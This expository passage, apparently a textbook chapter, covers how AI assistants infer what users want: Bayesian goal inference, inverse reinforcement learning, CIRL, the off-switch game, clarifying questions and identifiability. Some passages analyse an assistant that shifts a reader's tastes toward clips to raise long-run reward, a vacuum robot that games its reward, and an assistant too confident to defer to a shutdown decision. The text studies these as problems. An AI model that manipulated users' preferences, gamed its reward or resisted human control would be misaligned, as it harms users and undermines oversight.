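Even a perfect policy model is not enough for the assistant to decide how to help. Suppose the tea is in the right cupboard, but the user reaches for the left one to get it. The model correctly predicts that the user will open the left door. An assistant that simply carried out predicted actions would open that door for the user, which would not help them get the tea.

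*AssistanceZero* tested an assistant of roughly this kind. A network trained on 10,000 simulated building sessions predicted the builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. It built 2.3% of the house and saved the simulated user about 5 of 245 actions. The assistant that estimated the goal and planned around the user built 26%. The two were also trained differently, so the missing goal estimate may not explain the whole gap.

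The rule with an error rate and the noisily rational formula can separate good actions from mistakes only because the designer has supplied a target $G$ or a value $Q$. For example, a press to the right is a mistake only if the user wants something on the left. An imitation model trained on many mornings in the kitchen has neither, so it would predict both the habitual reach for the wrong cupboard and the deliberate reach for the coffee without marking either as a mistake. To know which reach to help with, the assistant also needs an estimate of what the user wants.

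## What the user wants

A reward model of the user estimates what the user wants and how much they want it. The simplest kind assigns a probability to each goal on a list, such as 70% to tea and 30% to coffee. A fuller kind estimates a reward function $R(s, a, s'; \theta)$, whose unknown parameters $\theta$ might include how much this person prefers fresh coffee to instant and how much they dislike waiting. An assistant can decide which cupboard to open using only the list of goals, but it needs a reward function to decide whether better coffee is worth another four minutes.

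### Three meanings of "want"

A user who reaches for coffee at ten in the evening wants coffee at that moment. On reflection, they might prefer a good night's sleep and approve of an assistant that mentioned the time. The company that sells the assistant may have trained it to serve as many drinks as possible.

The user's actions are good evidence of what they are pursuing. They are weaker evidence of what the user would approve of, and the assistant might learn more about that by asking. The designer chooses the reward used in training, and it can differ from both. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. The best policy for that reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

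Developers often train chatbots to produce single replies that people rate highly, which, as *AssistanceZero* points out, discourages the chatbots from asking clarifying questions. *AssistanceZero* argues that the assistant in an assistance game has an incentive to find out what the user wants, because its score depends on the user's real reward and not on the user's feedback.

Most of the methods below infer what the user is pursuing and then help with it. This assumes that the user would approve of the pursuit on reflection, which is a safe assumption when someone is making a cup of tea but a poor one when they are starting a fourth hour of videos.

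### One hidden goal

Fern and colleagues model a user who has one goal from a known list and keeps it until the task is finished. The assistant sees the world and the user's actions, but not the goal. After each action $a$ in state $s$, it updates the probability of every goal $g$ with Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid O_t) \propto P(g \mid O_{t-1})\, \pi_U(a \mid s, g).$$

Here $O_t$ is everything the assistant has observed up to step $t$.

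The assistant then has to choose its own action $a'$. If it knew the goal, it could calculate the value $Q_g(s, a')$ of each option. Since it doesn't, it averages over the goals:

$$\bar Q(s, a') = \sum_g P(g \mid O_t)\, Q_g(s, a').$$

One shortcut is to estimate $Q_g$ by simulating what happens if the assistant takes this one action and the user finishes alone.

Suppose that fetching the right drink saves the user 3 units of effort, fetching the wrong one adds 4, and waiting changes nothing. In the earlier kitchen example, the assistant gave tea a probability of 55% after the user opened the left cupboard. Fetching tea then has an expected value of $0.55 \cdot 3 - 0.45 \cdot 4 = -0.15$, so the assistant should wait. Once the user has looked past the coffee, the probability of tea is 96% and the expected value of fetching it rises to about 2.7.

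An assistant using this shortcut never asks the user a question, because asking saves no effort by itself and the calculation leaves out what the assistant could do with the answer. Fern and colleagues accept this limitation because people usually reveal their goals quickly by pursuing them.

Their proof that finding the best help is PSPACE-complete relies on a user whose actions reveal nothing about the goal. The user and the assistant take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The user wants one particular clause to be true but sets variables at random, so the assistant can't tell which clause it is. To be sure of success, the assistant needs a plan that makes every clause true whatever the user does, and finding such a plan is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

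The guarantees are better when users accept help that suits their goal and lose nothing by ignoring other help. The assistant can then offer whichever action suits the most probable group of remaining goals. Every refusal at least halves the probability of the goals that remain, so with eight equally likely goals the assistant makes at most three wrong offers. In general, the expected number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the goals in bits.

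Twelve computer science students tried the approach in two games. In one, they crossed a grid of rooms to collect wood, food or gold while the assistant opened doors. In the other, they followed one of eight recipes, and the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients but not pour them, because pouring is irreversible. The better of two assistants saved 55% of the user's actions in the first game and 64% in the second. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

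These savings are measured against the shortest possible solution without help, so people who make detours on their own may have gained more. But the software gave each player a goal from a list the assistant had, while someone at home may want a drink that the designers didn't think of.

Fern and colleagues also tested folder suggestions with a simulated user, on 810 recorded requests to open or save files among 226 folders. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 with an earlier system. The improvement came from considering every folder, including ones the user had never opened, and from revising the suggestions when the user ignored them.

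### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the parameters $\theta$ from behaviour. In Ng and Russell's 2000 version, the task is to find the reward function that the observed behaviour maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions usually fit. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because everything the user could do then earns the same reward.

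Bayesian IRL gives each candidate a probability instead of picking one. With a noisily rational user and a record $D$ of states and actions, the formula is

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta) \prod_t \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s_t, a_t)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s_t, a)}}.$$

$P(\theta)$ is the probability of $\theta$ before the assistant observes anything, and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of an action to a user with those parameters. The goal update from Fern and colleagues is the special case in which $\theta$ specifies a single goal.

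Suppose a user grinds fresh coffee, which takes four minutes longer than making instant. The assistant starts with equal probabilities that fresh coffee is worth two or six extra minutes to the user. With $\beta = 1$ per minute, a user who values it at two minutes would grind the beans 12% of the time, and one who values it at six would do so 88% of the time. After the assistant observes the user grinding beans one morning, the probability of the higher value is 88%, and after a second such morning it is 98%.

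The range of situations in the record matters as much as its length. More mornings like these would only slowly distinguish a user who thinks fresh coffee is worth six extra minutes from one who thinks it is worth sixty, since the first grinds the beans 88% of the time and the second almost always. A single morning when the grinder is broken and fresh coffee takes twenty minutes longer than instant would almost certainly show which user it is.

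### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Once an assistant has learned the user's reward function, it should want the user to get what they want, rather than simply adopt the reward function as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, though nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" criticizes standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for assuming that the user acts efficiently and ignores the observer. Making a cup of coffee quickly, for example, is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare beans are.

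Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is an early form of assistance game. The human and the robot both see the task state and each other's actions, and both receive the reward $R(s, a_U, a_A; \theta)$. Only the human knows the reward parameter $\theta$, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over it.

In one example, a human first makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot then concludes that staples matter much more and makes 90 of them, bringing the total value to 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference,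 it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Making one of each loses the human 0.02 at first but adds about 4 to the value of what the robot makes.

In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach, even if the robot's software assumes that they don't.

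Finding the best pair of policies is easier than solving a general Dec-POMDP, a two-agent problem whose worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, because $\theta$ is the only thing one agent knows and the other doesn't. The problem can therefore be reduced to one faced by a single coordinator who sees only what both agents see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "open the left door if you want coffee and the right one if you want tea". The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state is just the task state and $\theta$. The robot can act optimally using only the current task state and its belief about $\theta$, without the rest of the history.

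The coordinator still has many possible rules to choose from at each step. With three human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also drops the assumption that the human is rational.

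Both results hold only if the human has no private information besides their preferences. A user who misremembers where the tea is has a false belief as well as a preference, and an assistant that tracks only the preference will misinterpret why the user opened the cupboard. The coordinator is also hypothetical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that designers cannot program people to follow a joint plan, but suggest that the solutions might help to train people as teachers.

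"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested teaching in simulation with 500 random reward functions. A simulated human steered a robot around a map, and then the robot acted alone. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that maximised reward. An expert heads for the best spot and stays there, whereas a teacher also visits other good spots so that the robot learns about them too. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human's behaviour to be slightly noisy. A robot that expects perfection predicts the same path for many values of the reward parameters $\theta$, so the human can't signal which value is right.

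### Why an uncertain assistant has reason to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) isolates the reason to let the user decide. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human choose whether to allow it. Acting is worth $U$ to the human, who knows this value, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, the three options are worth

$$\mathbb{E}[U], \qquad 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)].$$

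The last is never lower than the others, and it is higher whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the kitchen assistant is 80% sure that the user wants tea. Fetching it immediately is worth $0.8 \cdot 3 - 0.2 \cdot 4 = 1.6$. Offering to fetch it is worth 2.4, because the user will stop the assistant if it is wrong. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability $\epsilon$, the offer is worth $2.4 - 3.2\epsilon$, which is better than acting immediately as long as the user errs less than 25% of the time. At 96% certainty, offering is better only if the user errs less than about 5% of the time. The incentive to defer depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how reliable it thinks the user is. An assistant that is overconfident about what the user wants will defer too rarely.

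*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which chance draws the value of the action from a known distribution. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that its model of an irrational human is unrealistic because that human always picks the worse option. They instead study people who reason sensibly within limits, and prove that with such people the robot stays under human supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what the human wants, which a system that outputs only its single best guess doesn't do.

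An assistant can do useful work while it waits to learn what the user wants. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an assistant that will learn the true reward function later but can find out nothing more about it until then. The best policy balances expected reward now against the ability to pursue whichever reward function turns out to be right. In the kitchen, the assistant can boil the kettle immediately, since both tea and coffee need hot water, but it should not open the last packet of beans yet.

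### Zero-shot assistance

CIRL assumes that the assistant knows everything about how the user decides except what they want. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, drop this assumption. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has no earlier data about this user's aims. It has to infer both the reward parameters $\theta$ and a set of bias parameters $\phi$ while it is helping:

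$$P(\theta, \phi \mid D) \propto P(\theta)\,P(\phi) \prod_t \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, a'_t; \theta, \phi).$$

Here $a'_t$ is the assistant's advice and $\hat\pi$ is its model of how the user responds. In this model, the user first picks the best action $a$ they can think of and then compares it with the suggestion. They switch with probability

$$P(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_2 (\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a))}},$$

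where $\hat Q$ is an action's value as the user sees it, biases included. With $\beta_2 = 1$, the user accepts a suggestion that looks better by 2 points 88% of the time, and one that looks worse by 2 points only 12% of the time. The chance of acceptance therefore depends on the advice, whereas in Dieckow and Murena's simplest model it was a fixed number.

In the first experiment, simulated users planned a 12-hour day trip, choosing from 100 sights. About half of them had an anchoring bias and refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If a user turns down a museum 800 metres away, the assistant has to consider that the user may dislike museums or may be anchoring. Suggesting a similar museum 300 metres away helps the assistant distinguish between these explanations. The assistant plans with a tree search that accounts for how much each response would reveal.

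Over 75 simulated trips, De Peuter and Kaski compared this adviser with an unassisted user and with three assistants that made decisions themselves. One assistant took over after watching the user, and another took over after asking the user to compare pairs of trips. The third acted by default but returned control to the user when it was unsure. From the 18th interaction onwards, users with the adviser had significantly better trips than users in any other condition. An adviser that could also change the itinerary directly was ahead from the eighth interaction.

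Inferring whether each user had the anchoring bias also helped. Versions of the assistant that assumed everyone had it, or that nobody did, were significantly worse after 11 interactions.

The second experiment ran 20 simulations of a business that decides how much of three products to make. The users overestimated or underestimated demand to varying degrees. The table shows the average reward over 50 decisions.

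| Form of help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Acts, but returns control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Watches ten decisions, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advises and sometimes acts | 175.0 |
| Only advises | 185.5 |
| Takes over, knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice alone did almost as well as an assistant that knew exactly what the user wanted. But it took the most effort from the user, who made all 50 decisions. Users who wanted to make very few decisions were better off letting the assistant take over immediately and act on its initial assumptions.

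De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage to users being able to ignore bad advice, whereas a bad action changes the plan. Users must recognise bad advice to ignore it. The simulated users recognised it just as the assistant's model described, but a person who trusts the assistant too much may not.

The designers also decided what counts as a bias. Someone who refuses every sight more than 500 metres away may dislike walking, in which case an assistant that works around the refusal is overriding a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone is not always enough to distinguish a bias from a preference.

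### Asking before acting

An assistant can often avoid this guesswork by asking, though each question takes time. Suppose that, in the kitchen example, a question takes 0.5 units of the user's effort and always gets a correct answer. The assistant then fetches the right drink, so asking is worth $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. If the assistant gives tea a probability $p$, fetching it immediately is worth $7p - 4$, so asking is better when $p$ is below about 93%. At the earlier 55%, the assistant waited under the simple helping rule, but asking would have been worth far more than waiting.

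*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to conversations, where the possible goals are too varied for standard POMDP methods. At each turn, the assistant updates its belief about the user's intent, estimates how much a question would improve its help, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with the value of acting now. If the user can correct mistakes, the assistant also counts what it would learn from acting.

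The user also has to be able to answer the question. A robot might show two almost identical routes and ask which one the user prefers. The question looks informative because the robot can't predict the answer, but the user can't tell the routes apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) therefore has the robot choose questions based partly on the user's ability to answer them, and derives a rule for when to stop asking.

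Researchers disagree more about how to measure the burden of questions on the user than about whether it exists. *PACT* (2026) scores a household robot by its accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time without asking anything scores 0.80, and one that asks a question every fourth step must always be right to match that. This penalty is reasonable when a mistake means fetching the wrong cup, but far too high when it means throwing away someone's medicine.

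In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 language models use questions to find out what a user wants. They had a language model turn fully described tasks into vague opening requests. A user looking for a toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant could talk to the simulated user for up to 15 turns before committing to a task. To measure the assistant's belief about what the user wanted, they had it rank 15 candidate tasks after each turn, in a separate thread that did not affect the conversation.

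With the vaguest requests, the models' first choice was correct on average 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for command-line tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. GPT-5.4 typically committed to a choice within about two turns. Qwen3.5-9B talked for six to nine turns and was right about as often, so short conversations were not the only problem.

Fifty people then took the assistant's role for five of the shopping tasks, with more specific opening requests. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the median model. The standard errors are 7 points for the people and 6 for GLM-5.1, so the gap between them could be due to chance. The gap between people and the median model is less likely to be. The results also varied a lot by product. Nearly all the models did better than people at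 identifying the dog treats and worse at identifying the travel mug.

In a second test, Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of conversations that people had conducted and asked them to pick the product. Median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could therefore interpret the answers, but their own questions had not produced answers as useful.

Reinforcement learning helped somewhat, raising the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on vague shopping requests from 15% to 24%. It also reduced the share of conversations in which the model was confident and wrong from 53% to 19%, which matters for an assistant that has to know when to ask. All models were tested with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and newer models may well do better.

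Dai and colleagues checked their simulated users against real ones. Assistants identified the right product 42% of the time with simulated users and 41% with people. But the people described things they had already bought, so the comparison doesn't cover someone who starts with a vague wish and works out what they want during the conversation.

### Users who do not yet know what they want

People often discover what they like by trying it. Users cannot base their choices on a reward function they don't know, so an assistant that assumes those choices show their preferences can misjudge what they want.

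*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* analyses the problem for repeated choices. In each round, the human requests an option, the assistant picks one, and the human experiences the reward. The assistant sees the requests but never the rewards. If the human already knows the best option and requests it most often, the assistant can just pick the most requested option, and the expected total loss stays finite however many rounds there are.

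The same rule can fail badly with a human who is still learning. Suppose a user has enjoyed black tea and has tried green tea only once, when it was badly brewed. They now ask for black tea every morning, and the assistant serves it. If the user would have preferred well-brewed green tea, neither will find out. The paper proves that such a user and assistant can get stuck on a worse option permanently.

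An assistant that models the user's learning can serve each kind of tea at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise serve the one the user has requested most often. The user then tries every tea often enough to judge it. As long as the user most often requests the tea that has been best on average so far, the share of rounds in which the assistant serves a worse one approaches zero.

A user's requests can be useful to the assistant even when they look unwise. Suppose someone orders the same tea again after a good cup and switches at random after a bad one. Alone, this person keeps returning to bad teas. But the assistant can infer from each request whether the last cup was good, and so learn on the person's behalf which teas are better. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the person and assistant together had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

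But the assistant needs an accurate model of how the user learns. One type of simulated learner gained 2.1 points of reward from an assistant with the right model, but lost reward with each assistant that had a different model. The assistant designed for that learner also helped the other imperfect learners, which suggests that some models of learning are safer defaults.

The best reply to the objection is that the reward function can stay fixed while the user's knowledge of it changes. That knowledge belongs in the internal state, with its own transition function. This reply works for tastes that exist before the user discovers them. Its drawback is that the assistant sometimes serves green tea to a user who asked for black. Suggesting the green tea would be more polite, but the user may refuse and learn nothing.

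Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, later reviewed it in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan still agrees with its central point that ignoring that people are learning can prevent them from learning. But the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and the paper offers no practical way to build the insight into real systems. All of the paper's users were standard learning algorithms, and Chan thinks even a simple application to real human data would have made it much stronger.

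### Incomplete preferences

A reward function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Some choices don't seem to work like this. For example, a person may be unable to rank a flat near their parents against one near their work. If they thought the flats were equally good, taking ten euros off the rent of either one would decide it, but often they still can't choose.

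Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to the assistant if they have to choose anyway, as people do when they compare pairs of chatbot replies for training. They may pick one reply today and the other tomorrow, but the inconsistency comes from the demand for an answer. Besides making the estimate less accurate, forcing people to choose can weaken the incentive that the off-switch game depends on, because an assistant has less reason to defer to someone who seems unreliable.

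A reward function that gives the two flats equal rewards can explain why a noisily rational user picks each half of the time, but it wrongly predicts that a small rent reduction will consistently decide the choice. An assistant using it would also conclude that the choice hardly matters, when it may be one of the most important the user makes that year.

A better reply is to keep the mathematics but use several reward functions at once. Suppose the flat near the parents scores 8 for family and 3 for career, and the one near work scores 4 and 7. A third flat scores 7 and 2. The assistant can rule out the third, since the first is better on both counts, and leave the user to choose between the other two. This assistant decides less on its own, and with many reward functions it may rule out almost nothing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) raises the possibility that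 no consistent reward function exists, and trains an assistant without one.

### Preferences that the assistant changes

An assistant that is around every day can change what its user wants. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this with a dynamic-reward MDP, in which the reward parameters change along with the state:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

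The assistant's action $a_t$ can therefore affect the next $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence in this setting.

Suppose a reader gets 5 points a day from long articles and 2 from short clips. After a month of clips, their tastes have changed, and they get 3 from articles and 6 from clips. An assistant that maximises long-run reward, scoring each day by the reader's tastes at the time, will recommend clips from the first day. The reader loses 3 points a day for a month and then gains 1 point a day for as long as the habit lasts, so the gains make up for the losses about four months after the start. By the reader's original tastes, every day of clips is a loss. Both calculations use accurate estimates of what the reader wants, but the first uses their tastes on each day and the second uses their tastes at the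 start.

The assistant can treat $\theta$ as another part of the user's internal state to predict, which lets it foresee its own influence on $\theta$. But it also needs a rule for scoring the outcome, and no amount of data about the reader determines whether their earlier or later tastes should count.

Always using the original tastes would keep the assistant from gaining by changing them, but it would also rule out changes that people welcome. A beginner who finds Japanese novels tedious may come to love them, and an assistant that went by the beginner's tastes would never recommend one. A more promising rule is to allow influence only if the user would approve of it both before and after. The beginner who signed up for lessons probably would, while the reader of long articles would object to the month of clips beforehand, however much they enjoyed clips later. Under this rule, the assistant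 has to ask users what they approve of on reflection, because it can't infer that from their clicks.

Recent tests of assistants mostly leave out changes in what the user wants. In the 2026 experiments by Dai and colleagues, the user's task stays fixed throughout the conversation, and they list drifting preferences among the things their simulated users cannot reproduce. A kitchen assistant would face this problem within weeks. If it brings coffee every evening because the user once reached for it at ten o'clock, the user may get into the habit of drinking it, and the assistant will then have plenty of evidence for a preference it helped create.

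## Telling the four apart from behaviour

Different combinations of rewards, internal state, perception and policy can produce the same action. A user model is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, single it out as the right one.

### One open cupboard, four explanations

Suppose the assistant in the kitchen considers four explanations when the user opens the left cupboard, where the coffee is and the tea used to be. The table shows how likely the assistant thinks each explanation is, and how likely the two actions that follow would be under each.

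| Explanation | Probability at first | Chance of opening left | Probability after "left" | Chance of then opening right | Probability after "left, then right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee (rewards) | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Wants tea, thinks it is still on the left (internal state) | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Wants tea, could not read the new label (observations) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
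| Wants tea, knows where it is, but may slip (policy) | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

After the left door opens, the most likely single explanation is one in which the user wants coffee, but the user probably wants tea, because the explanations involving tea are more likely in total. With the payoffs used earlier (3 units saved for the right drink, 4 lost for the wrong one), fetching coffee has an expected value of about −0.7, so the assistant should wait.

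An assistant that assumes every tea-drinker knows where the tea is has only two explanations. Either the user wants coffee, with probability 0.3, or the user has made a slip, with probability 0.7. The same open door raises the probability of coffee to 0.79, and fetching coffee now seems to be worth about 1.6. If the table is right, this assistant hands over the wrong drink more often than not.

When the user closes the left cupboard and opens the right one, the four-way assistant nearly rules out coffee. The two-way assistant's estimate returns to exactly 0.3, so it has learned nothing from the search, because each of its explanations predicts one of the two actions well and the other badly.

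The four-way assistant still can't tell whether the user has an outdated belief or can't read the label. The user's first action made the outdated belief 1.8 times as likely as the unreadable label, and the second action didn't change that ratio because both explanations predicted it equally well. The user has already found today's tea, but the answer still affects whether to print a larger label.

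### Why behaviour is not enough

These calculations give definite answers only because the designers supplied the chances in the table. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published in 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could conclude without those chances.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about the person except the rewards, so it combines internal state, perception and the choice of actions. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy $\pi$, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up. The observer then has to find a planner and a reward function for which $p(R) = \pi$.

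Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce $\pi$. The user in the kitchen might want nothing and happen to open the left door and then the right. Or they might want to open those doors in that order and be perfect at it. Or they might want to avoid doing so and always choose the worst action.

A sensible explanation also has a mirror image. Define a reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

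$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so someone who wants tea and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like someone who hates tea and gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, that an assistant can't play safe either. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

The obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue as follows:

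1. Running the planner on the reward function produces $\pi$, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself.
2. Given $\pi$, a programmer can write each of the three odd pairs in a few extra lines. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Flipping two signs also takes very little code, so the mirror image of the sensible pair is about as simple as the sensible pair.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the odd ones. Their reason is that a sensible account of a person contains a lot of detail about their biases, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But the mirror image is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true, because an observer can't use simplicity to work out whether the user likes tea or hates it.

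### Replies to the result

A program's length depends on the language, and someone could invent a language with a one-character name for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like flipping a sign, have short programs. They also consider counting a program's running time, but the pair in which the user wants nothing would stay as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three odd pairs, but not a mixture that uses one odd pair in some situations and another in the rest.

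A better reply is to look at how people decide as well as what they do. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These rewards are exact opposites, but each leads her to stay in when combined with a different belief about who will win. If Alice were a program, we could read which estimate she uses, provided the variable called "probability of winning" means what its name suggests. If she is human, we would first have to work out what her brain states represent.

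People judge each other's motives all the time, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. So under the theorem, an observer can still learn what people want, but only by assuming something about how they pursue it.

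Practical systems make such assumptions and can work well. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. A route planner often doesn't need to separate the four objects, since a driver who likes the coast road and one who takes it out of habit may both be happy to see it suggested.

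### Two patients who skip the same sessions

A physical-therapy app has more need to know why its users act as they do. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, model recovery as a chain of steps towards a goal such as a healed shoulder. If every session brings certain progress, a patient who is $d$ sessions from the goal values carrying on at

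$$V(d) = g\,\gamma^{d} - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $g$ is the value of the goal, $c$ is the burden of one session, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains when the reward is delayed by one more session.

Suppose giving up is worth 0 and each session has a burden of 1. Ana values a healed shoulder at 10 but discounts the future heavily, with $\gamma = 0.6$. Ben values it at only 4 but is patient, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

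| Sessions from the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of carrying on, Ana | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Value of carrying on, Ben | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Both patients exercise when three or fewer sessions remain and skip when more remain. Their policies are the same in this task, so a longer record of it would not help the app tell them apart.

Ana and Ben need different help. Nofshin and colleagues mention a technique in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now, so that they discount it less. If this raised Ana's discount factor to 0.9, she would exercise from six sessions away. Ben's is already 0.9, so he might respond instead to a less tedious routine, or he may be right that his shoulder isn't worth the trouble.

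*Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop et al., 2023) adds confidence as another possible cause. Patients may believe that a session has a 10% chance of helping when the real chance is 60%. *Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham et al., 2023) holds the rewards fixed and maps which combinations of discounting and confidence lead to the same behaviour. In a small simulated world with a modest reward nearby and a larger one further off, people's choices showed whether they discounted heavily, but mostly not how confident they were.

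How much this matters depends on what the app can do. Shin and colleagues left out messages that raise the value of the goal because they considered these similar to messages that reduce discounting. An app that sends everybody the same motivational message doesn't need to distinguish Ana from Ben.

### When part of the user model is wrong

Designers usually fix some parts of the user model and infer the rest. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much an error in the assumed policy affects the inferred rewards.

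For any record of continuous actions, such as how hard someone pushes a joystick, there is a possible person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose inferred rewards are far from their true ones. This worst case takes bad luck, because the person's departures from the model must fall on precisely the actions in the record.

The typical case looks better. Suppose, roughly, that as an option becomes more rewarding, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Under a precise version of this assumption,

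$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^{*}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right].$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward parameters. The right side averages the gap between the person's real policy $\pi^{*}$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ over the situations the person gets into. Here $c$ is now a constant that measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the average gap halves the limit on this squared error.

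Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated people who underestimated the role of chance, were short-sighted or were still learning. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained one model to imitate all ten. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the assumed policy moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation model's policy. The Lunar Lander test was easy, because the only unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad.

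Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. The noisily rational model still identifies the best policies if people's most likely action is always the best one, a condition that fails when someone habitually opens the wrong cupboard. It also tolerates any error in $\beta$, the consistency of the user's choices. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because behaviour depends only on the product of consistency and reward, so a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred rewards.

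Errors in the discount factor or the transition function are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an error in either one, however small, can leave the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022 they had presumed that a small error of this kind would do little harm.

For the discount factor, the problem comes from bonuses that cancel out. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and add

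$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

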